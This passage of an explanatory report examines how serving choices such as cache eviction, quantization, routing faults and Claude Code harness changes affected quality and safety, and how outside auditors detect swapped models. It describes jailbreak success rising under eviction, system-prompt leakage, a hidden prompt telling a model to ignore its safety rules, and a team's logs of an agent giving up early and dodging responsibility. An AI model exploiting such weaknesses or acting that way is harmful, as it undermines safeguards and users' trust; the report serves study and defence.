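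As compression increased, the models kept following the directive but stopped obeying the defence, and leakage rose sharply. Leakage fell again at the highest compression levels because the models had lost the text they would have leaked. A provider that checked only whether the model still followed its directive could therefore have chosen a compression level at which the model leaked that directive. Checking for leaks only at extreme compression could also miss the problem.

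StreamingLLM and SnapKV discarded far more of the defence than of the directive. When the researchers put the defence last, the models became worse at following the directive instead, although the effect was not symmetrical. The researchers propose fair eviction, which removes a similar share of tokens from every instruction. If a system prompt has 100 tokens of defence and 100 of directive, and the server has room for 100 in total, an ordinary rule might keep 20 tokens of the defence and 80 of the directive, while fair eviction keeps 50 of each. In the experiments, fair eviction reduced leakage and only slightly weakened the models' ability to follow the directive. Protecting a hand-picked list of keywords from eviction also helped.

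Equal shares are not enough to prevent leaks. K-Norm, one of the five eviction rules, already discarded tokens fairly evenly, but it discarded the wrong ones and the models still leaked their prompts. A leaked system prompt is much less harmful than instructions for a weapon, but system prompts often contain safety rules, and an eviction rule that doesn't distinguish them from other text may discard them too.

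### Eviction under attack

Eviction can also make jailbreaks more effective. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) applied an eviction method called FastKV to a Llama model with eight billion weights and kept 25% of the tokens. The success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.6% for attack prompts written with the help of the same model, and from 29.9% to 63.2% for prompts developed on a Mistral model. These rates are averages over ten random seeds. Ni and Lao suggest that the elaborate framing of a jailbreak attracts so much attention that the server keeps it and discards the harmful words, which the model needs in order to refuse.

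Their remedy adds a safety score to the eviction rule. They average the keys of a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and take the difference as a "harm anchor". A token whose key points in the anchor's direction loses some of its importance score, which makes the server more likely to discard it. This is slightly at odds with their explanation, since it removes more of the harmful words, although a model that has lost those words may also be unable to carry out the request. The penalty needs careful tuning, because when it was too strong, it removed so much of the prompt's content that the benefit reversed.

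### When refusals lose their stock phrases

A fall in measured refusals may reflect only a change of wording. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a three-billion-parameter Qwen model 200 harmful requests, each after about 2,000 tokens of neutral filler. They ran every prompt with the full cache and again with only the first four tokens and the last 30%. Refusals fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when counted by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". The rate barely changed (99.0% to 99.5%) when the same answers were scored by the HarmBench classifier, a language model trained to judge whether an answer complies with a harmful request.

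The keyword program and the classifier disagreed on 56 answers, and a human reader agreed with the classifier on 53 of them. Most were soft refusals, in which the model gave no harmful help but didn't use a standard refusal phrase. The two measures differed even more for a Llama model with three billion weights, whose refusal rate fell from 96% to 39% by the keyword count but stayed at 100% by the classifier. The Qwen model's refusal rate didn't fall by either measure when there was no filler or when SnapKV replaced the simple rule.

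The study is good evidence against keyword scoring but weaker evidence that eviction is safe. The last 30% of such a long prompt is more than 600 tokens, so the harmful request at the end should remain intact. The jailbreak experiments with FastKV tested a harder case, in which the server could discard parts of the request. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues switched to official HarmBench prompts, the classifier did detect a drop in refusals under eviction, from 97.0% to 92.5% (p = 0.035). This is modest evidence, because the study made about nine such comparisons and one of them could easily reach that level by chance.

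Any study that counts refusals by their wording could contain the same error. Kadadekar encountered it with batching, where most of the apparent flips were rewordings. Eviction removed stock refusal phrases while the refusals remained, which also casts doubt on treating the loss of those phrases as a warning sign, as Kadadekar's index for quantized weights does. Keyword scoring can also make the opposite error and count a harmful answer as a refusal because the model apologized before giving it.

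The objection doesn't refute the results on quantized caches. Xu and colleagues used a trained classifier, WildGuard, and had two people label 200 answers without knowing which model or cache format had produced them. The labellers counted an answer as compliance if it gave usable harmful help, even after a warning, and counted gibberish as refusal. The classifier matched their agreed labels 94% of the time. Qwen-2.5-7B's flip rate at four bits was 90.5% by the human labels and 90.3% by the classifier. It is surprising that a model with a perplexity of 45,000 could still give usable help, so this result deserves an independent check. The leakage experiments measured copied text, so they don't depend on recognizing refusals.

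### How close the tests come to commercial use

A commercial cache could plausibly use eight bits per value. Epoch AI assumed that size in its cost estimate for Kimi K2.6, and vLLM offers an eight-bit format, FP8, as an ordinary option. When Xu and colleagues simulated a cache of eight-bit whole numbers, every model's refusal rate on AdvBench stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original. The vLLM test shows that an FP8 cache can do much worse than this simulation, but so far this has been shown only for Qwen-2.5-7B. Providers would learn more from repeating that test on larger and newer models than from another experiment at two bits.

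Larger models were less affected by moderate compression. Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-24B kept their refusals at four bits, but the Qwen model lost nearly all of them at two bits. Both models are much smaller than Kimi K2.6, and none of the studies tested a closed commercial service.

The eviction experiments are further from everyday conditions. Chen, Zhou and colleagues describe theirs as a stress test, with repeated filler text in place of the documents and earlier messages of a real conversation. They recommend measuring refusals again with the eviction rule, context length and kind of prompt found in the actual service, and scoring the same answers with more than one judge.

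The largest gap in these tests is context length. Providers have most reason to compress the cache when conversations are long, but most of the harmful requests were short and came with little or no earlier text. In one check, Xu and colleagues put up to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before the requests and found no steady worsening at four bits. When they spread the harmful requests over several turns, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals at four bits and Mistral-7B lost none. A coding agent's prompt can reach 128,000 tokens, about sixteen times the longest context in which they measured refusals.

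## Failures in live services and why they took weeks to find

Most of the experiments on batching, quantization and cache compression used open models that researchers ran on their own machines. There is less evidence about closed commercial services, and much of it comes from providers who explained what went wrong after customers complained. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts, which together cover six changes to Claude or to the products built around it. Each change made answers worse for between four days and nearly five weeks before engineers reversed it.

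Neither account reports a measured change in safety behaviour. They describe broken code, stray characters and an agent that forgot its own decisions. The accounts are still relevant to the premise that routine checks can miss a change, because Anthropic had checks in place and explains in some detail how they failed.

### Misrouted requests and stray characters

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and early September 2025. On August 5, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. The share began to climb on August 29, after engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic does not explain why servers meant for long prompts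 gave worse answers to short ones.

The percentage of requests understates how many people were affected. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong kind of server, a developer who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

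But the errors clustered among certain users because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so a server that had handled a request was likely to get the follow-up messages too. Some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their public reports contradicted each other. Misrouting rarely affected customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

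On August 25 engineers introduced another fault, this time on Google's TPU chips. An optimization meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when engineers rolled the change back. It was probably the easiest of the three faults to recognize, because Thai characters in an English sentence are hard to mistake for ordinary variation.

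### How the most probable token disappeared

The remaining fault came from a repair. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities for the next token are spread across tens of chips. Before drawing a token, the server keeps only the most probable candidates, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a combined threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. This method, called top-p sampling, requires the server to rank tokens whose probabilities are on different chips.

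In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which it should always pick that token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to mixed precision. Claude's probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but part of the chip works natively in 32 bits, so the compiler (the program that turns code into chip instructions) converts some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations could then rank different tokens as the most probable.

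A simplified example shows how a token can vanish this way. Suppose one operation finds that the highest probability is 0.3004. Another then searches for the token with that probability in a list of probabilities rounded to three decimal places. The most likely token is listed at 0.300, below 0.3004, so the search finds nothing.

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that dealt with the precision problem. The December workaround now seemed unnecessary, so the engineers removed it. They didn't know it had also been masking a different bug, in an operation called approximate top-k. This operation finds the k most probable tokens quickly by tolerating mistakes among the least probable ones, which hardly ever matter. The bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results and lose the most probable token.

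Losing that token changes an answer far more than rounding does. Suppose the candidates have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. If the server loses the first and rescales the others, they become 60%, 30% and 10%, so a word that should be picked 6% of the time is picked 60% of the time. In the earlier example of a large model choosing between "Sorry" and "Sure", losing "Sorry" would leave only "Sure". Anthropic reports nothing of this kind, and a model that starts with "Sure" can still go on to refuse. But the server could pick a token that safety training had made unlikely, even with the model's weights intact.

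The bug was also hard to isolate. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on September 4. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported matching symptoms. It also did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the bug there.

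Anthropic eventually switched to exact top-k, although it was slightly less efficient. While investigating, engineers had found that the exact method no longer carried the heavy performance penalty that had once justified the approximation.

### Why the checks missed the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests before a release. Engineers also try the new version by hand and deploy it to a small "canary" group first. None of these checks caught the three faults.

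One reason the failures took weeks to find is that a rare fault barely changes an average score. Suppose that misrouted answers were 50 points less accurate than normal ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, average accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, close to the smallest loss that Kübler and colleagues could detect with more than 25,000 questions. With 16% misrouted, it would fall by eight points, which any decent benchmark should detect. But a benchmark can detect a routing error only if its questions pass through the same router as customers' requests. Anthropic now promises to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors, which suggests that its earlier tests did not cover that route well enough.

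Anthropic says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which also made the failures harder to detect. If a coding agent writes a line with a syntax error, for instance, the program fails to run, and the agent reads the error message and corrects the line. The benchmark still counts the task as solved, so the score is the same even though the user has waited longer and paid for more tokens.

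A canary release works best for faults that appear soon and often. A fault that depends on batch size may stay hidden in a small trial, because the trial's traffic may never produce the batches that trigger it. A traffic adjustment turned the routing error from a nuisance into a serious problem, and engineers had no particular reason to suspect that adjustment of affecting the quality of answers.

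Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers they were trying to reproduce. A provider that let its staff read all conversations would probably find such faults sooner, but its customers would have less privacy.

That left complaints, which were hard to interpret. In early August they looked like the usual grumbling. By late August they were frequent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. When they spiked on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Three overlapping faults were affecting different models on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to any one cause.

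Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of dated incident notices for customers, reported on September 9 that engineers had found and resolved two faults. It gave September 4 as the end of the routing error, but according to the later postmortem, the fix finished reaching Anthropic's own platform only on September 16, and Bedrock by September 18. The September 9 notice also omitted the stray characters, although engineers had rolled back the change that caused them a week earlier. Customers would have had to wait for the full postmortem on September 17 to work out which answers to distrust.

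Anthropic's usual checks include safety evaluations, and those evidently showed no problem either. Refusals may have been unaffected, or some may have failed in the affected requests and the tests were not sensitive enough to show it. A fault in 0.8% of requests could lower a 99% refusal rate by at most 0.8 percentage points, to about 98.2%, and a test with a few hundred prompts would usually miss that.

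### Three changes to Claude Code

Users began complaining again in early 2026, mainly about Claude Code. By mid-April, Fortune was covering the dispute in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Fortune (2026) later reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that security professionals had warned of dangerously poor code. Some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

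Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the decline to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The company says that neither the API, through which developers call the models directly, nor the underlying inference layer was affected, so the decline did not come from rounding the weights or compressing the cache. The changes were to the reasoning effort, the conversation history and the system prompt, all of which a product can set before it sends a request to the same model.

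On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers with much shorter waits, and it helped users stay within their usage limits. Anthropic announced the change and explained its reasons in a message inside the program. Users could switch back to high, and Anthropic redesigned the setting to make it more visible, but most kept the default. After further complaints, the company called medium effort "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed the decision on April 7.

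The second change, on March 26, was meant to reduce computation when a user returned to an old conversation. Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far with every request, including the model's earlier reasoning. While the conversation is active, prefix caching lets the server reuse its earlier processing of that text. If the user is away for long enough, the server discards the stored prompt and has to process all of it again on the next request. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny, a member of the Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of context pauses for an hour and then uses up a significant part of their usage allowance on the next message.

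Anthropic intended Claude Code to delete older reasoning once, on the first request after an hour's pause. Because of a bug, it deleted older reasoning again on every turn for the rest of the session. If Claude reasoned three times after the pause, it should have had all three pieces of reasoning available at the next step, but the bug left only the last. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, Claude could lose reasoning from its current task. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

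The bug probably added more computation than the original plan would have saved. Each deletion changed the text of the conversation, so it no longer matched the cached copy and the server had to process much of it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances faster than expected.

The error appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it was missed by human reviewers, automated reviews, several kinds of software test and staff using the product themselves. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on April 10. They later had Claude review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had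 all the relevant code to read, and Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7 on April 16. The new model tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. On one test, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

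A loss that small is easy to miss. If a model passes 70% of the 500 tasks in a test, the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a true fall of three points looks much like noise. This is also a reason for some caution about the finding itself. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks the test contained or how many other tests showed no drop, and the more tests engineers run, the more likely one is to show a drop by chance. Both models lost about the same amount, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

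### What the changes could mean for an agent's safety

Anthropic measured only quality, but two of these changes affected things that matter for safety when an agent acts on a user's computer. For example, Claude might decide against running a script because it would delete customer records. If that conclusion appears only in its reasoning and Claude Code then deletes the reasoning, Claude may consider the script again without the warning, though it might well reach the same conclusion. A safety test made up of short, separate requests would not reveal this fault, because it occurred only in long sessions with a pause in the middle.

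The word limit could also make the agent harder to supervise. A user who watches Claude Code relies partly on what it writes between steps, and 25 words leave little room to explain a risky command. These are plausible mechanisms rather than reported harms.

The warnings about poor code describe a more direct risk. An agent that writes software less carefully may introduce security holes even if it never complies with a harmful request, and a refusal test would not detect them.

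### What one group of users measured

Before Anthropic published its findings, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted an analysis on GitHub of her team's experience with Claude. According to InfoQ, it covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of the model's thinking and 234,760 tool calls. She reported that Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

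Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. The team also used a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to finish, to catch it giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. TechRadar reports that these violations rose from none in early March to about ten a day afterwards.

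The timing fits the lower reasoning effort that Anthropic introduced on March 4, and one would expect an agent that thinks less to do fewer reads before each edit. However, the numbers come from one group of engineers doing one kind of work, with no comparison group. The initial count of zero may also partly reflect when the team began using the script.

Missing logs also weaken the analysis. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a version with identical counts, benvanik (2026) says that Claude itself produced the analysis and that the logs for January, which the poster remembered as a good month, had been lost. Only a summary of that best period survives. The poster also says that quality started to decline in February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic identified. Either something else changed that month or the impression was wrong, and Anthropic's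 report doesn't establish which.

Even so, Willison (2026), a software developer, noted the day after Anthropic's update that the complaints had a real basis. He wrote that problems in the harness, the program that surrounds the model and supplies its context, had directly affected users, though the models themselves were not to blame. Laurenzo's team had found a change by counting ordinary actions, such as reads and edits, in its own logs, but Anthropic's tests initially failed to reproduce it.

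### Deliberate savings, faults and denials

Anthropic made some of the six changes deliberately and others by accident. One was both, because the company meant to delete old reasoning once but accidentally kept deleting it.

| Change | Aim | Decision or fault | Days until reversed or fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short requests sent to long-prompt servers | None | Fault, made worse by a traffic change | 30 |
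| Stray characters on TPUs | Speed | Fault | 8 |
| Lost top token | More accurate sampling | Fault | 9 to 17, depending on the model |
| Medium reasoning effort | Shorter waits, lower usage | Decision | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning | Cheaper return to idle sessions | Decision with a faulty implementation | 15 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | Shorter answers | Decision | 4 |

In its 2025 report, Anthropic wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Its 2026 update says that the company never intentionally degrades its models. Both statements can be true even though Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort, knowing that answers would get slightly worse. The lower effort applied regardless of time or load, and it didn't change the model itself. But many customers would read the 2026 statement as a promise about the quality of the answers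 they receive, which it doesn't cover.

Some users doubted that speed was the real motive. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut the cost of idle sessions and that latency was "a convenient excuse". Anthropic mentions both speed and cost, saying that the deletion would reduce users' cost of resuming a session. The two aims are hard to separate from outside because a model that produces or processes fewer tokens answers sooner and frees chips for other customers.

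The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links the changes to an industry-wide shortage of computing capacity. It also notes that Anthropic's API had recently been available only 98.95% of the time, compared with the usual cloud standard of 99.99%. This makes a cost motive plausible but doesn't show that cost led to any particular change.

OpenAI has faced the same suspicion. The Decoder reports that users accused it of making GPT-4 "dumber" in the second half of 2023, and that the company denied having changed its models significantly after release.

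Subscribers have since taken Anthropic to court. *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, 2026) reported in July on a proposed class action in a California federal court, in which a subscriber alleges that Anthropic reduced access to Claude and made backend decisions that lowered its quality. *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (Shopifreaks, 2026) describes a complaint by Isabelo Pascual on behalf of people who subscribed directly between March 4 and May 6. Pascual bases the complaint on the problems Anthropic had acknowledged in Claude Code and on a change that used up session limits faster during busy weekday hours, and says that Anthropic refunded nobody for this period.

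These are allegations about money and service, not safety. Panin (2026), in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control*, gives the combined case's name as In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation and writes that Anthropic "intentionally degraded" its service. Panin runs an AI computing company and argues that firms should run models on their own hardware. Anthropic has admitted to deliberate changes that turned out badly, which is different from setting out to make the product worse.

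A separate lawsuit, Kahn v. Anthropic, is easy to confuse with this one. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* explains that Kahn is about whether an advertised "5x or 20x more usage" applies to each session or to a whole month. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, filed on November 6, 2026, partly granted Anthropic's request to dismiss the case but let some claims go forward, without deciding whether they are true. The order has no bearing on whether Claude's answers got worse.

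### When a cheaper model answers

OpenAI also had a routing fault when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. GPT-5 combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model, and in ChatGPT a router chose between them for each request. The next day Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the automatic switch had not worked for part of launch day and that GPT-5 had seemed much less capable as a result. He promised to adjust how the router chose between models and to show more clearly which model was answering.

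OpenAI explained that fault within about a day, while Anthropic took a month to fix its own routing error. A failure that many people encounter on launch day is much easier to notice than one that affects 0.8% of requests in an ordinary week.

A router can also send work to a cheaper model when nothing has malfunctioned. According to InfoQ, Reddit users found that Claude Code sends tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper Claude model, more often than they expected, and that this is visible only in its detailed logs. Anthropic's update does not discuss the practice. One user pointed out that a person at the keyboard notices a poor result and corrects it, but in an automated pipeline the damage may not become apparent until several tasks later. This is a safety problem because a test of Opus provides no evidence about the tasks that Haiku carries out, even if the user believes that Opus did all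 the work.

### Does less reasoning weaken refusals?

Lowering a model's reasoning effort can make it worse at programming without making it more willing to help with harmful requests, but there are reasons to suspect that it sometimes has both effects. In Kaplan's drift experiment, the damage from harmful training appeared only with reasoning switched off.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI attacked two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while letting them think for longer. Many kinds of attack succeeded less often as thinking time rose, in some cases almost never, although there were important exceptions. If more thinking protects a model, less thinking should remove some of that protection, so a provider that lowers the default reasoning effort to save computing power may make the model less safe as well as less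 intelligent.

Longer reasoning doesn't always make a model more robust. Wu and colleagues, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), found a similar benefit in smaller open models when attackers couldn't see the reasoning, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when attackers could see it. A longer chain of thought contains more text in which something harmful or secret can appear, so a lower effort setting could be safer for a service that exposes its reasoning.

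These findings don't show what happened to refusals in Claude Code between March 4 and April 7, because medium effort is quite different from no reasoning and Opus 4.6 is a different model from those in the experiments. Anthropic could have measured the effect by giving the model the same harmful requests at both settings, ideally in long agent sessions as well as single questions. Its update gives results only for intelligence and waiting time.

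### What Anthropic changed afterwards

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working version of the model from a broken one. It also promised tools for investigating complaints without giving engineers wider access to private conversations. It asked users to keep reporting problems because their examples had helped isolate the causes.

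These measures did not prevent the problems of 2026. More tests on the inference servers would not have revealed them, because the servers were working correctly and the changes were in the program that sent them requests. Staff who used Claude Code every day often ran an internal version that differed from the public one.

Anthropic therefore said that more of its staff would use the exact public version. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. It is less clear whether Anthropic will tell users about each change to the prompt. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked it to do at least that, because its published benchmark results came from an older prompt.

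For any change that could "trade off against intelligence", Anthropic will also use a wider set of tests, a waiting period and a gradual release. These checks would cover another cut in reasoning effort. But Kadadekar found compressed models that kept their quality scores while their refusals collapsed, and such a change would not trigger the extra checks unless someone also asked whether it could affect safety.

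## Detecting a changed model from outside

Stella Laurenzo's team at AMD could show that Claude Code had changed because the team had kept its own logs. Most customers, researchers and regulators have no comparable records and can judge a service only by its replies, unless the developer publishes the weights and they can run a copy for comparison. Statistical tests can still show that something has changed, but they can rarely identify what.

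In an early attempt, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Critics objected that the study confused changed behaviour with lost capability. For example, a model that starts putting formatting marks around its code can fail an automatic test even if the code is as good as before. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues add in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the versions were openly different, so the study was not evidence of a hidden change. Later methods avoid the first objection by testing only whether the outputs differ, so they do not show whether the new outputs are worse.

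### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a standard statistical one of deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts to a host and to a trusted reference, usually a copy of the published weights. For a closed model, the reference can be earlier answers from the same service, if someone saved them.

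Two long answers sampled at a temperature of 1 rarely match exactly, even if they come from the same model. Gao and colleagues therefore count the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. Their test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the host's sample − 2 × average similarity between the two samples

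Suppose that, on average, two reference answers agree at 20 of 50 positions, two of the host's answers agree at 22, and a reference answer and a host's answer agree at 15. The statistic is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. It should be close to zero if the models are identical. To see whether chance could produce a 12, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this hundreds of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 12 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

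In trials with 25 Wikipedia passages and ten continuations of each, the test detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made) with a median power of 77.4%. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but it was weak at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each of them one company's service for one Llama model, in the summer of 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights at both 32 and 16 bits. All four of Perplexity's failed, and one of them was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two hosts that disclosed a change likely to affect outputs, in its case quantization. Either the tested endpoints were not quantized or the test missed it. (Liang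 is a co-founder of Together AI. The researchers declared this and shared no results with any host before publication.)

### Ranking answers to ordinary questions

A dishonest host could learn to recognize repeated requests to continue Wikipedia passages and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder to spot by asking the host each question only once and taking the questions from real conversations with ChatGPT. The tester's own computer then does most of the computation, generating 100 reference answers to each of 100 questions.

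A program then scores every answer by its choice of words. For each token, it finds the token's position in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm and averages the results. An answer made up entirely of the model's first choices scores zero, and less likely words raise the score. If the host's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.37. When the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from this:

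ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Here n is the number of questions and r_i is the i-th smallest rank. With four questions, ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give a value of 0.02. If the host keeps choosing less likely words and its ranks are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the value is 0.38.

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that used an altered model for between 0% and 100% of requests, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The table gives the averages for their test and for the test by Gao and colleagues.

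| Altered model | Rank test | Sample comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |

The tests allow a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the rank test's results for eight-bit Mistral and Gemma are no better than chance. Both methods were much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The rank test averaged 86% to 90% in those trials.

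On a live Mistral endpoint run by Hugging Face, the sample comparison raised an alarm in every trial, but only because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%, while the rank test's rate was 19% both before and after. However, the rank test requires a working copy of the genuine model, so nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run it on Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

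### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some services return log probabilities with their text. These are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens, so a probability of 30% appears as −1.20. They contain far more information than the chosen token alone. If a token's probability falls from 30% to 29%, the change is very hard to detect from samples of text, but the log probability falls from −1.20 to −1.24.

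In the method that Chauvin and colleagues published in December 2025, the tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output. Because batching and hardware make the numbers wobble, the tester repeats the request, averages each token's log probability and compares the averages with those from an earlier period:

S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the earlier and later averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. If one token's average moves from −1.20 to −1.25 and another's from −1.90 to −1.80, then S = (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075. As before, randomly reshuffling the samples shows whether chance could explain the result.

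On models with up to eight billion weights, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, as well as the removal of about one weight in a thousand. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. Hourly monitoring with this method would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, versus $146 for the sample comparison.

Few services return the necessary log probabilities. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, 164 (23%) did. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They set a high threshold to limit false alarms but had no independent record of what the providers had done. At least one of the 37, at a host called Chutes, was probably a superficial change in how the software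 turned tokens into text.

When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method can't distinguish a new model from a new set of chips, and it misses changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner. It would also have missed the Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning, because its one-letter message has no earlier reasoning to delete. In the first weeks of Anthropic's routing fault, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, an hourly probe would have reached one about once every five days.

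### Retuning or substitution?

A test that flags every difference will flag most hosts, because each host chooses its own software and settings. Two methods from 2026 are meant to separate honest tuning from substitution, in which a host charges for one model and serves a cheaper one, but they set the boundary between the two differently.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, introduced IRIS in July. The tester asks for short random strings, such as eight random digits. Language models are poor at randomness, and each has its own habits. A program learns these from known models and then flags strings that would be unusual for the advertised one. The number of flagged strings also indicates how many requests went to a cheaper model:

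share of requests = (f − a) / (q − a)

Here f is the proportion of the host's strings that the program flags, and a and q are the proportions it flags for the genuine model and the cheaper one. If f is 14%, a is 2% and q is 62%, the cheaper model answered 0.12/0.60, or 20%, of the requests. In simulations where 30% of requests went to another model, 80 strings were enough to detect the substitution with an average power of 85%, excluding pairs of models too similar to test.

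Zhang and colleagues do not aim to detect changes to temperature, decoding or reasoning effort, because these bring no extra profit to a host that bills by the token. They do count serving a four-bit model in place of a 16-bit one as cheating. Their method, IRIS, is fairly insensitive to temperature. It estimated that 4% of answers came from another model when only the temperature had changed, against 53% after a real swap. But in a live comparison of companies hosting the same open model, it distinguished the hosts in 14 of 15 pairs, which the researchers attribute to quantization and differences in kernels. Hosts can use different kernels without cheating, so a flag from IRIS is not proof of cheating.

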